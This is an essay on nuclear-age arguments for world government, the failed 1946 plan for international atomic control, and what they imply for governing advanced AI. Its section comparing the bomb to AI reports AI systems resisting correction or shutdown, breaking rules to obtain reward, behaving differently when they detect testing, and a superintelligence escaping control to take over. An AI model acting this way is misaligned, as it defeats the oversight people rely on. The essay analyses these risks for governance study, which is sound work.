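# World-government arguments from the nuclear age and their use for AI existential risk

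## The argument that a threat to the species requires an authority above states

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *World Government* (2006) defines world government as the idea of all humankind united under one common political authority. Dante already argued for it, saying that only a ruler above all kings could keep peace among them. After August 1945 its supporters argued more bluntly that several states would soon hold a weapon able to end civilisation, and that with no authority above those states, one of them would sooner or later use it. Albert Einstein wrote in 1946 that the nations must create a world government with sole control of offensive weapons. According to Campbell Craig's *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* (2008), Einstein and other prominent Americans wanted a world state at once, less out of idealism than because they thought nothing else could prevent a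 third world war. The campaign had mostly collapsed by the 1950s, after the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy failed and the Cold War set in. Some scholars now ask whether the same reasoning holds for AI systems that humans might be unable to control.

### Anarchy, and what could replace it

Scholars of international relations call world politics anarchic, meaning that no authority above states can enforce rules on them. Anarchy in this sense doesn't imply disorder, since states can still trade, sign treaties and keep them.

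Realists explain world politics by the competition of states for power and security, and they treat anarchy, the lack of a common authority above states, as its basic fact. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Realism in International Relations* explains that under anarchy each state has to look after its own survival, so power matters more than anything else in its dealings with other states. Even a state that wants only safety then has reason to arm. Its neighbours cannot be sure of its intentions, so they arm too, and everyone ends up less safe. John Herz named this problem the security dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He traced it to groups living side by side "without being organized into a higher unity", and he saw the atomic standoff of his day as an extreme case of something that had troubled human societies since the dawn of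 history.

An authority that ended anarchy among states could have narrow or broad powers. A supranational authority is a body whose decisions bind states even when they object, in a field that might be as narrow as uranium enrichment. A world state is a supranational authority that holds the monopoly of legitimate force over the whole world, a definition adapted from the sociologist Max Weber's account of the ordinary state. Alexander Wendt (2003) argues in *Why a World State Is Inevitable* that a world state would require states to stop seeing one another as routine physical threats, treat an attack on one as an attack on all, and obey binding decisions about the use of force. It need not resemble a national government. Wendt would let countries keep their armies and local politics, does not require a single leader, and thinks that a completed European Union extended worldwide would qualify.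 World government is a looser term for any set of institutions that governs the whole world, whether or not it is a state.

The difference in size matters because it is easy to argue for a small authority and then conclude that the world needs a large one. For example, showing that the world needs binding rules on plutonium does not show that it needs an authority with a monopoly of force.

### The premises

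Advocates have put the case in many ways. Reduced to its parts, it runs like this:

1. A technology threatens everyone.
2. States without a common superior cannot reliably restrain it.
3. Only an authority above states can.
4. Survival outweighs sovereignty.

Therefore humanity needs an authority above states.

The claim that the bomb threatened everyone was weaker at first than people assumed. Daniel Deudney points out in *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* that world-government thinking dominated the nuclear debate between about 1945 and 1960. Much of it came before the superpowers had built large arsenals, before anyone had a thermonuclear weapon, and well before anyone understood what a nuclear war would do to the planet. Scientists didn't work out until the 1970s that soot and nitrogen oxides from burning cities could destroy much of the ozone layer,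 or until the 1980s that the soot could block enough sunlight to ruin harvests for years. So the argument for world government lost public support just as the evidence that the bomb threatened everyone improved.

The claim that states cannot restrain the technology by themselves goes back to an argument by Thomas Hobbes, though he would not have accepted it. In *Leviathan* (1651) he argued that individuals should submit to a common power because even the weak can kill the strong, which leaves nobody safe without one. He exempted states because they protect the livelihoods of their subjects, so anarchy among states does not bring the misery that anarchy among individuals does, and because states are much harder to destroy than people are to kill. Deudney replies, and Wendt agrees, that nuclear missiles removed this exemption by making states easy to destroy.

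This is a good answer to Hobbes because it shows that states now have the motive that drives individuals to accept a common power. But it does not show that states will fail to restrain themselves without one, and defenders of nuclear deterrence would say that fear of retaliation restrains them. Craig replies, borrowing a remark from the novelist Martin Amis, that deterrence "can't last out the necessary timespan". The superpowers came close to nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, in a quarrel that he thinks did not affect either side's basic security, and in some later crisis a warning system may fail or a leader may panic.

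### How small risks add up

The point about time has a simple arithmetic behind it. Suppose that each of *N* actors has the same chance *p* of causing a disaster in any given year, and that the actors and the years are independent of one another. The chance that an actor gets through one year safely is 1 − *p*. The chance that all of them get through *T* years is (1 − *p*)^(*NT*), so the chance of at least one disaster is

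1 − (1 − *p*)^(*NT*).

If each of ten actors carries a yearly risk of 1 per cent, the formula gives about 87 per cent over twenty years. These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured *p* for nuclear war or for AI. The formula is useful for seeing what changes the result.

| Yearly risk per actor | Actors | Years | Chance of at least one disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 20 | 87% |
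| 0.5% | 10 | 20 | 63% |
| 1% | 5 | 20 | 63% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 20 | 18% |
| 1% | 1 | 20 | 18% |
| 1% | 1 | 200 | 87% |

This calculation does not show that only a world state would reduce the risk. Ten actors who each become ten times more careful reduce it as much over twenty years as a monopoly that is no more careful than before. The monopoly in the last row also only delays the danger, since the risk reaches 87 per cent again after two centuries. An authority above states helps if it lowers *p* or *N*, but a treaty, a safer design or a working hotline can do the same.

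The assumptions are also open to some doubt. Actors differ in how safe they are. Nine perfectly safe actors and one with a yearly risk of 10 per cent give an 88 per cent chance of disaster over twenty years, which is why people who worry about this want restraint to cover everybody. Uncertainty about the risk, by contrast, lowers the overall chance of disaster. Someone who thinks the true yearly risk per actor is equally likely to be 2 per cent or zero still has an average estimate of 1 per cent, but the chance of disaster for ten actors over twenty years is then 49 per cent, because half the time there is no risk to accumulate. Many people seem to be similarly uncertain about AI.

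The argument also assumes that *p* stays constant. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, call it a "statistical near-certainty" that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run. That follows if the yearly risk stays above some fixed level greater than zero. But a total yearly risk that starts at 1 per cent and halves every decade gives only about an 18 per cent chance of failure over all future time. The dispute is therefore about whether states under anarchy can keep reducing the risk or whether the security dilemma keeps raising it again.

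### Whether only a superior authority will do

Craig thinks sovereign states cannot permanently reduce the risk of nuclear war, because it remains possible as long as they have nuclear arsenals. The only permanent remedy he sees is an entity strong enough to stop states from acquiring and using nuclear weapons. Wendt similarly objects that softer arrangements do not hold a rogue great power to account. Others disagree that such an entity is the only remedy. Scholars of the "international society" school hold that states can live by shared norms with no authority above them, and Deudney, who is also alarmed about nuclear weapons, wants binding mutual restraint without a world state.

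The strength of this argument depends on how much damage one violator can do before other states react. A state that secretly assembles a few warheads has done something terrible, but it has not ended civilisation, and the others have time to respond. If a single breach can end civilisation, inspection followed by protest is useless, and the case for an authority that can intervene beforehand is much stronger.

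The argument rests on the premise that survival outweighs sovereignty. But states would give up sovereignty for certain in exchange for a reduction of unknown size in the chance of extinction. Kenneth Waltz, the leading neorealist, preferred sovereign states because he expected a world government to pursue its own organisational interests at the expense of everyone else's freedom, and Immanuel Kant feared that it would become a despotism from which no one could flee. Some people would refuse the trade even if the risk of extinction were high, as the Cold War slogan "better dead than Red" suggests. So the premise holds only if the authority would not itself be a disaster on a comparable scale.

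### Necessary, desirable, attainable, inevitable

People who argue about world government often misunderstand each other, because "we need it" can mean four different things. World government is necessary if humanity will not survive for long without it. It is desirable if the world would be better with it, all things considered. It is attainable if there is some way to get there from the present, and inevitable if it will eventually come about despite any obstacles.

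A world government could be necessary without being possible. According to Deudney, the realist Hans Morgenthau thought a world state was necessary but impossible until people felt a loyalty to the world like their loyalty to nations. Jean-Jacques Rousseau admired an eighteenth-century plan for a federation of Europe's rulers but saw no way to establish it short of revolution, which he thought might do more harm in a moment than the federation would prevent for ages. The objection that a world government will never exist therefore doesn't refute someone who claims only that it is necessary, since both might be right and the species would then remain in danger.

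Wendt argues that a world state is inevitable. In his theory, individuals and states struggle for recognition, anarchy makes their wars ever more destructive, and the system cannot become stable until a world state guarantees everyone recognition. He guesses that this will take less than a century, though his argument does not depend on the date. As evidence of a trend, he cites the anthropologist Robert Carneiro's estimate that the world had 600,000 independent political communities in 1000 BC, against fewer than 200 today. That trend is also compatible with a final number of fifty, and Wendt concedes that decolonisation increased the count in the twentieth century. Deudney makes a weaker claim, that states may now need security on a world scale but may still fail to build it.

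At most, the four premises support the claim that an authority above states is necessary, and that it is desirable if it can itself be made safe. They do not cover how to establish one.

### Repair, reform and revolution

Deudney sorts answers to the nuclear question by how much of the political order they would change, and his scale works for AI too. Advocates of *repair* would leave states, war and world order as they are and look for better strategy and weapons, because they see the bomb as one more in a long series of military innovations. Advocates of *reform* would also keep states and anarchy, but they rely on deterrence and would add diplomacy and arms control to make it less likely to fail. Advocates of *revolution* believe that survival requires changing the order itself, especially the role of the state. Deudney calls this view nuclear one-worldism. Some of its adherents want a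 world state, while others reject one because they fear it would turn totalitarian.

The scale classifies positions by the remedy they propose, not by how alarmed their proponents are. Many scholars call deterrence "the nuclear revolution", but Deudney classes it as reform because it leaves sovereign states in charge of their weapons. Rendall and colleagues think that a race to build superhuman AI could end in human extinction, yet they mainly advise the United States to work on safety, alone and with others, and to avoid provoking China into a race, which is also reform. A government that simply tries to build superhuman AI first is pursuing repair.

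### From the bomb to AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them. Loss of control means that humans can no longer correct or stop AI systems whose aims differ from their own. Rendall and colleagues explain how this could result from training. Developers train systems partly by rewarding good behaviour, but the reward depends on what a system does, not why, so systems with different goals can behave alike in training and differently later. Whatever a system's goal is, more resources help to achieve it and a shutdown prevents it. A capable system with the wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction, even without any hostility towards humans. The likelihood of this is disputed. Rose Hadshar's 2023 review of the evidence, which Rendall and colleagues quote, found it hard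 to be extremely confident either that the risk is large or that it is absent.

Rendall and colleagues write that some AI systems already knowingly break the rules meant to constrain them when this helps them obtain reward. They cite two August 2026 reports, one by OpenAI and one by the evaluation organisation METR, on a hacking incident that involved AI agents, OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They also cite a 2026 incident report from the UK AI Security Institute. Humans have not fully lost control of such systems as long as they can still stop them, but the rule-breaking suggests that a rule alone will not constrain a system that gains by breaking it.

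AI differs from nuclear weapons in two ways that matter for the argument. First, the danger may be an agent rather than a weapon. A warhead does nothing until somebody launches it, and deterrence works by frightening the people who could. Threatening a government with retaliation does not stop an AI system that the government no longer controls. Second, AI is harder to inspect. Rendall and colleagues note that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adjust their behaviour, a problem that uranium inspectors do not have. They add that a superintelligence that escaped human control could end international anarchy by taking the top position itself. Nick Bostrom's term "singleton", for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, allows for that outcome. A monopoly of nuclear weapons would remove nuclear war between states,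 but a single authority in charge of AI development could still lose control of what it built.

The other departure is that private companies build the technology. A company, unlike a state, is already subject to a government, which could restrain it through ordinary law without any world authority. Rendall and colleagues observe that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners on safety, but that this is difficult beyond the reach of a sovereign state. They add that opponents of AI regulation, including the Trump administration, already cite the risk of losing ground to competitors. If governments hold back from restraining their companies for that reason, the security dilemma returns and extends to companies, so the number of actors can be large. A 2020 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite counted 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries. If each carried a yearly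 risk of only 0.1 per cent, the chance of disaster within twenty years would be 76 per cent. Presumably few of those programmes could have built anything so dangerous, which would make the true *N* much smaller. A government can also lower *p* for its own developers by regulating them, without a world authority.

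## The 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy

In June 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, offered to eventually give them up to an international authority that would run the world's dangerous nuclear plants. The Soviet Union refused the terms. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) call this a rare moment when great powers seriously discussed how to avoid an arms race in a new technology. The authority's supranational powers would have been narrow. It would have controlled states' use of uranium but left them their armies.

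### What Einstein and Russell wanted

The best-known advocates of world government wanted much more than that. In the *Atlantic Monthly* of November 1945, Einstein proposed that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union found a world government and give it all their military strength and the secret of the bomb. To ease Soviet distrust, he suggested that the Soviet Union write the first draft of the world government's constitution. The government would have power over military matters and could intervene in countries where a minority oppressed the majority, but it would have no other powers. Einstein admitted that he feared a tyrannical world government, but he feared another war more.

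The philosopher Bertrand Russell made a harsher case in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 1946. His international government would own the only atomic bombs, the only factories able to make them, and the only air force and battleships. Each of its military units would mix soldiers from many nations so that none could become a national army. Russell thought an international body was pointless unless it could overpower any state that defied it, and he was dismissive of the United Nations as it then stood.

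Some people who feared the bomb did not ask for a world state. *One World or None*, a 1946 collection by Einstein, Niels Bohr, Robert Oppenheimer and others, included an essay by the physicist Leo Szilard on whether inspection could prevent an arms race. In another essay, the columnist Walter Lippmann argued for world laws that would apply to individuals as well as governments.

The urgency of international control depended on how long the American monopoly would last. In the same collection, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe guessed that a determined country could build a bomb in about five years. According to Zaidi and Dafoe, the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant had already warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. Leslie Groves, the general who had run the Manhattan Project, usually said twenty. The scientists were about right, since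 the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. But Groves controlled the secret information, and in early 1946 President Truman believed his estimate.

Four Soviet scientists, including the physicists Sergei Vavilov and Abram Ioffe, answered Einstein in a 1947 open letter, writing that a world government would be a cover for American capitalism to dominate everyone else. Einstein replied in 1948 that they attacked anarchy in economic life while defending it among states, and that avoiding total destruction had to come before any other aim. That is a fair reply to someone who puts sovereignty ahead of survival, but it does not answer their main complaint, which was about who would run the government. Soviet diplomats had already made the same complaint about the much more limited American plan.

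### A monopoly instead of inspection

Stalin agreed in December 1945 to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. To prepare an American position, Secretary of State James Byrnes set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, a former head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency. Oppenheimer led its consultants. They finished the Acheson-Lilienthal report in March 1946.

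The consultants thought that inspection alone would fail. A country with a nuclear power programme has good reasons to own uranium mines, refineries and reactors, but each also brings it closer to a bomb. Inspectors would have to watch all of them in every country and judge what the owners intended. The consultants preferred to bar states from the dangerous activities altogether. If no country may mine uranium, a national uranium mine is a violation whatever its owner's intentions, and inspectors only have to find it.

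Under the plan, an Atomic Development Authority would own the mines and refineries and run the plants that had military uses. It would also do its own research on both weapons and peaceful uses. States could still operate power stations under the Authority's licence and inspection, using fuel that it had "denatured", or treated so that nobody could make a bomb from it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that such treatment is not technically possible, though people believed at the time that it was. The consultants therefore based their division between safe and dangerous activities partly on a mistake. Röhrlich adds in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that states disputed where to draw that line and later adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones.

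The consultants also planned for the Authority's collapse. The Authority would spread its plants across many countries so that no single country would end up with most of them if the arrangement broke down. A government tempted to seize the plants on its own soil would know that its rivals could do the same. This made joining less risky, at least once the plants existed. Until then the United States would continue its atomic work, and it would hand over its bombs only in the last stage.

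### Baruch's terms and Gromyko's reply

Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch opened on 14 June by telling the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005). He had changed the plan to leave mining and refining to private industry, under the Authority's inspection or licence, and he wanted a survey of Soviet resources as a first step. Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack, and no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape it.

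Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, made a counter-proposal five days later. States would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would punish violations under its own law. Two committees under the Security Council would exchange scientific information and monitor compliance, and the veto would stay.

Each side asked the other to take the main risk first. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose its resources while the United States still had bombs, and Gromyko wanted the United States to disarm before anyone had shown that the controls worked. In December 1946 ten members of the UN Atomic Energy Commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

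Baruch spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, and his critics thought that effort was wasted. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, argued that if a country broke the treaty, the others could respond as they saw fit, including by declaring war, whatever happened in the Security Council. Acheson and Lippmann made similar criticisms. The critics had a point, because an authority with no forces of its own can legally bind a great power, but enforcement still depends on other great powers being willing to fight. Einstein and Russell wanted to solve this problem by giving the armed forces to a world government. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to accept punishment as if such a government existed, although in practice the United States would have kept most of the power to punish.

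### Why the negotiations failed

Zaidi and Dafoe think that the plan's failure had more than enough causes. One was the order of its steps. Wallace told Truman that the Soviet Union's only bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its research and its uranium, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the United States gave up anything. The United States could then have abandoned the plan and kept the information. *Pravda* similarly asked why the Americans could go on making bombs through most of the process.

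A fairer schedule might have dealt with that, but not with the problem of inspection. Inspectors who could reassure Washington that the Soviet Union had no hidden bomb programme would also have found the plants that American bombers needed to hit. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors in principle, and openness could have threatened his regime. Zaidi and Dafoe find it hard to imagine monitoring that would have given the Americans enough information without the Soviet leadership seeing it as a threat to its existence.

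The Soviet Union also expected the United States to dominate the Authority. Dmitri Skobeltsyn, a physicist who advised its delegation, predicted in 1946 that any controlling organisation would probably be American in practice. The fear was reasonable, since many UN members were American allies, and it explains why the Soviet delegates cared about the veto even if the veto had little military value.

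Perhaps better American terms would have changed nothing, because Stalin wanted a bomb anyway. He committed himself fully to building one after August 1945, and he seems not to have been very afraid of an arms race. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb. The evidence about Soviet decisions is thinner, though, and Zaidi and Dafoe warn that historians have written much less about them than about American ones.

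American sincerity is also doubtful. In *The Resurgent Idea of World Government*, Craig writes that the plan's drafters quietly meant for its failure to clear the way for both countries' bomb projects. That seems too strong for Oppenheimer's group, who by all accounts believed in their proposal, but it fits Baruch better. Most historians conclude that he and his team preferred no deal to further concessions because they expected the United States to stay ahead for decades. By mid-1946 Truman's government had given up hope of an agreement, and both sides kept talking for propaganda.

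The episode gives some support to the premise that states cannot reliably restrain a dangerous technology by themselves, since both governments preferred an arms race to the controls on offer. But it is also evidence against the idea that a shared danger will lead states to create an authority above themselves, and it does not show whether such an authority would have worked. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that only very different circumstances could have produced an agreement, such as Stalin dying in 1945, a rough balance of nuclear and conventional power, or leaders who cared far more about the long term. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from a single case.

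Some people wanted to impose control by force. According to Craig, Russell once argued for waging war on the Soviet Union to establish a world government. Zaidi and Dafoe report that he wanted the United States to threaten war, though someone who heard one of his speeches remembered him calling for a nuclear attack. In 1949 the military analyst George Eliot proposed an ultimatum under which the United States would bomb Soviet atomic facilities unless the Soviet Union accepted the Baruch Plan. The American public was tired of war, and the U.S. government had poor intelligence about where those facilities were and had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947. Still, anyone who thinks that a world authority is necessary for survival, and that the chance to create one will soon pass, has a reason to consider war.

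Diplomats kept negotiating until the Soviet nuclear test of 1949. According to Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026), the UN commission dissolved in 1952, and from 1957 a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency applied partial measures against the spread of nuclear weapons.

### The lessons that AI researchers draw

Policymakers and researchers now often compare AI with nuclear weapons. Participants in a Washington roundtable in February 2026 did so frequently, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviews 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She searched two citation databases, a preprint server and the web for works in English, and added others from their reference lists. She sorted the works by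 the problem they address: the early years of a transformative technology, international security, international institutions and agreements, or domestic safety rules.

Hatz mainly finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ. Researchers can draw on it for a vocabulary of deterrence and arms control and for warnings about policies that failed, and it makes radical proposals respectable enough to discuss. This is reasonable, but Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations for AI, which probably favoured authors who had found the comparison helpful. She also counts learning that a nuclear policy would not work for AI as a useful lesson. By that standard the analogy can hardly fail to be useful, and its usefulness is little evidence of whether an Atomic Development Authority for AI would be a good idea.

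The Baruch Plan appears in this literature mostly as a warning. As Hatz reports, Boudreaux and colleagues concluded in RAND's *Insights from nuclear history for AI governance* (2025) that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. They expect rivals to reject any AI proposal that would do the same for one country's lead. They contrast the plan with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which they think became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to stop others from getting the bomb. The superpowers kept their own weapons under that treaty, so it is less encouraging for advocates of a world authority than it may look.

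Zaidi and Dafoe focus more on how policy was made. They point out that a shock can make extreme proposals acceptable for a while, and that hard-headed defenders of national power may support international control, but only weakly and briefly. In their account, secrecy did a lot of damage because Groves could win arguments by telling opponents that they lacked the facts, and nobody outside his circle could check his estimate of the Soviet programme. An AI company or security agency that alone knows what its systems can do would have the same advantage over its critics.

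*Cold War to Code War*, by ControlAI, a group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, blames the failure on countries' reluctance to give up sovereignty even when humanity would benefit. This explanation leaves out that the Soviet Union was being asked to give up sovereignty to a body it expected its main rival, the United States, to control, and that the United States would have kept its bombs until the end of the process. Signore Galilei suggests a more modest lesson, that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be much less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement. Some researchers have nevertheless revived the idea of an international monopoly for advanced AI.

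### Uranium and computing power

The Acheson-Lilienthal plan depended on uranium, because nobody could make a bomb without fissile material, and that material came from mines and large plants that an authority could own. The closest equivalent for AI is computing power, since developers train the most capable systems on very large numbers of specialised chips. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks that a nuclear-style regime may suit AI if it poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and relies on physical assets that someone can monitor and control. Sastry and colleagues (2024), as summarised by Hatz, argue that chips can be controlled this way because, unlike data or algorithms, they are tangible and come from a concentrated supply chain.

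The resemblance is weaker after training. Each bomb needs its own fissile material, so whoever controls the material limits the number of bombs. A trained model is a file of numerical weights, which a thief can copy without repeating the training. Running the model still requires chips, but usually far fewer than training it did. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine controls on hardware. They add that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Theft is a realistic worry. Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, and Toby Ord argues in his history of the project, which Hatz also reviews, that even security on that level would let key ideas leak to rivals.

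This also weakens the safeguard the consultants designed in case the Authority collapsed. A government that seized a nuclear plant would still have needed time to make bombs, and its rivals could have reacted in that time, whereas one that seized a data centre already holding a dangerous model could use it at once. Spreading the data centres across countries would keep any one state from seizing them all, but the model's weights could then leak from more places.

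The attempt to control uranium gives another reason to doubt that controlling an input is enough. Groves secretly tried to buy up the world's uranium, and in December 1945 he claimed that the United States and its partners controlled 97 per cent of world output. He thought that the Soviet Union had only low-grade ore, which it could not exploit quickly without a revolution in extraction techniques. The Soviet Union tested a bomb less than four years later. A country shut out of the chip trade could similarly make its own chips or learn to train capable systems with fewer of them. Controls might still delay it, and a delay of a few years could matter a great deal if AI developers used the time to make their systems safer.

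Monitoring is harder for AI in some ways, though monitoring the bomb was harder than people tend to think. In 1949 American and British aircraft picked up radioactive traces of the Soviet test, and Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* contrasts this with the difficulty of judging how far a rival's AI has advanced. But the aircraft detected the bomb only after it had exploded, and the test surprised most American intelligence officials and military planners. An AI authority would need to detect a dangerous training run before it finished, which is closer to what inspectors would have had to do under the 1946 plan.

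The bomb also had a clearer threshold than AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, while the strategic value of AI is continuous. Zaidi and Dafoe add that more warheads matter little once a state can retaliate after any attack, and that AI has no obvious plateau like this. This makes the bargain of 1968 harder to repeat. The superpowers agreed to limit the spread of the bomb after each had enough weapons to feel reasonably secure, but competitors in AI may never reach a level at which they feel secure.

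Ownership is another large difference. The American government could offer its atomic plants to the United Nations because it owned them. Most leading AI systems belong to companies. *Silicon Sovereigns* (Chesterman, 2025) cites a Stanford count in which industry had released all but three of the dozens of significant models tracked in 2022. A government that wanted to transfer its AI capacity to an international body would first have to nationalise these companies or regulate them very tightly, and the companies and their investors would resist.

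Finally, nobody in 1946 could doubt that atomic bombs destroyed cities, whereas the danger that humans will lose control of AI is disputed. Zaidi and Dafoe describe AI accident risks as more subtle and dependent on theory. Hiroshima did not bring governments together in 1946, because Stalin and many American officials looked at the ruins and saw a weapon they needed. An AI disaster on that scale might not unite governments either, though many people assume it would. American bombs threatened mainly other countries, so the United States could feel safer by building more. An uncontrollable AI system would also threaten the country that built it. A government that believed this would have a selfish reason to hold back even if its rivals did not, and no government had such a reason in 1946. But it would have to be convinced before the disaster happened.

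## The realist case for a world state, from Morgenthau to Craig

Einstein and Russell wrote about world government as outsiders to the study of international relations, a field in which realists had made their names by criticising such plans. Reinhold Niebuhr, an American Protestant theologian, was a leading realist. In a review of proposals for the post-war world, Niebuhr (1942) distinguished idealists, who wanted a single global government, from realists, who doubted that anyone could create one. Yet Craig reports in *The Resurgent Idea of World Government* that by about 1960 both Niebuhr and Hans Morgenthau, whose textbook introduced generations of American students to realism, had concluded that a world state was logically necessary.

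They were still pessimistic about human nature and expected states without a common superior to fight sooner or later, but they now believed that a great war could kill almost everyone. Anyone who believes both things has to give up either anarchy between states or the hope of survival. Some realists had reached this conclusion earlier. *Realist Rationale for World Government* (Kielm 2022), an essay for a group that promotes a union of democracies, names Frederick Schuman and Georg Schwarzenberger, who both argued that only a federal world government could end war between states. Schwarzenberger added that only the Atlantic democracies were ready for a federation.

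### No world state before a world community

In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), Morgenthau argued that there could be no permanent peace "without a state coextensive with the confines of the political world" (quoted in Kielm). But he also wrote that such a state "cannot be established under present moral, social, and political conditions" (quoted in Nøhr, *The Existentialistic Premise of the Thermonuclear Dilemma*, 2012).

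Both claims come from Morgenthau's account of peace inside countries. A national government keeps rival groups from fighting partly because it can overpower any of them. But force is enough only if few people have to be coerced, so most citizens must also feel a loyalty to the country that outweighs their quarrels and expect some justice from its institutions. Without that support, the government faces a civil war. A world state would need the same support, but Morgenthau thought nearly everyone's strongest loyalty was to a nation.

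Morgenthau used John Stuart Mill's test for new forms of government to consider whether people would accept a world government, do what was needed to keep it standing, and do what it required of them. He concluded that they would do none of these, which seems right for 1948. But Mill asked only whether people would support the government, while Morgenthau concluded that a world community had to exist first, which is a much stronger condition. He cited the United States, where the colonists already formed a community before they wrote a constitution. The example supports his argument less well than he needed, since the union broke apart in 1861 and the federal government restored it by force.

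Niebuhr was harsher. In *The Illusion of World Government* (*Foreign Affairs*, April 1949), he objected that nobody except a tyrant can create a government by decree, and that a government can do only a little to unite people who don't already belong together. He thought that trade, a shared fear of annihilation and a sense of duty to foreigners gave the world some of the ties it needed, but not nearly enough. He was especially doubtful about fear, writing that peoples had often united against a common enemy but had never formed a community out of fear of one another. In *World Community and World Government*, reissued by the magazine *Providence* in 2021, he wrote more generally that "governments presuppose community and in turn perfect it; but they cannot create it".

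Morgenthau and Niebuhr agreed about what was possible in the late 1940s but differed over how to treat the ideal of a world state. Morgenthau taught that a world state was the correct solution to war and hoped that diplomacy might slowly build the community it required. Niebuhr thought its advocates were deluding themselves and wanted Americans to extend the few international ties they had.

### What thermonuclear weapons changed

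Realists had always advised states to be ready for war as a last resort. In the 1950s the superpowers acquired thermonuclear bombs, which can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb, and then missiles to carry them. Nøhr, drawing on Craig's 2003 book about the realists, says that Morgenthau and Niebuhr saw their own advice stop making sense as they learned what a thermonuclear war would do. Morgenthau called it "absurd" to keep war as the last resort between states.

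Morgenthau thought people had failed to notice the change because they saw nuclear war as a larger version of earlier wars. In his 1961 essay *Death in the Nuclear Age*, excerpted by Arms Control Wonk (2018), he argued that a hero's death has meaning because it comes from "an individual decision which chooses death over life". Someone killed by a missile along with the rest of the country has made no such decision. In *The Four Paradoxes of Nuclear Strategy* (1964), he added that people's ideas and institutions still belonged to an age that had ended.

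In *Solving the Nuclear Dilemma* (2019), Craig quotes Morgenthau as writing that the threat of nuclear war suggests "the abolition of international relations itself", through the merger of all states into one that would hold a monopoly of the most destructive weapons. Morgenthau had already told a Senate subcommittee in 1957 that effective general disarmament "is tantamount to the establishment of a world government". Every country knew that any other could hide a few weapons, so none would disarm completely unless some authority could check the others and force them to comply.

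Craig describes this as a reversal of Morgenthau's earlier "categorical rejection" of world government. That seems too strong, because Morgenthau had already argued in his 1948 textbook that permanent peace required a world state. He changed his mind about how urgently one was needed. In 1948 he could treat permanent peace as a distant ideal, but by 1960 he thought civilisation might not survive without it.

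Morgenthau still had no way to reach a world state. In the 1960 edition of his textbook he wrote that "a mutually satisfactory settlement of the power contest is a precondition for disarmament". The United States and the Soviet Union would have to settle their rivalry before they could agree to an authority stronger than either of them, but as long as each feared the other's weapons, they had good reason to continue it. Morgenthau rejected the shortcuts of having the West disarm alone or conquer the Soviet Union. He recommended negotiation, modest arms control and otherwise muddling through.

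His readers have found this combination puzzling. *Echoes of a Forgotten Past* (2012) attributes to James Speer and Craig the view that Morgenthau's world state was "effectively speculation" because the odds of getting one were so low. The review also notes that he sharply criticised President Eisenhower's caution about war between 1956 and 1959. A scholar can believe that only a world state would bring lasting safety and still have to advise a president who must manage without one. But it is hard to see why someone who expected a great war to end civilisation would urge his government to be more willing to risk one.

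The evidence that Niebuhr changed his mind comes mostly from Craig's reading of him. Niebuhr argued in 1949 that a world government was unattainable. If Craig is right, he later came to think that it was also necessary, which didn't require him to retract anything he had written in 1949.

### A state that can no longer protect anyone

John Herz, who named the security dilemma, argued in *Rise and Demise of the Territorial State* (1957) that people had come to accept sovereign states because these states protected them. Gunpowder made castles and town walls useless, so the area a ruler could defend grew to a whole country behind a fortified frontier. An invader had to break through this "hard shell" to reach the people inside. Blockades, propaganda and bombers weakened the shell, and nuclear missiles fly over it. Kielm compares the older states to billiard balls and today's to eggs.

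Herz began the article by saying that people who studied world politics in 1957 doubted whether they could rely on the nuclear stalemate, which experts assured them had ruled out major war. He hoped that an attitude he called universalism would spread, and did not conclude that the world needed a superstate. When destruction threatens everybody, each nation's interest in its own survival coincides with humanity's, and he thought that leaders might learn to make policy accordingly. In *International Politics in the Atomic Age* (1959), Herz proposed a "holding operation" in which the two blocs would respect each other's spheres and avoid provocations while the new attitude took hold.

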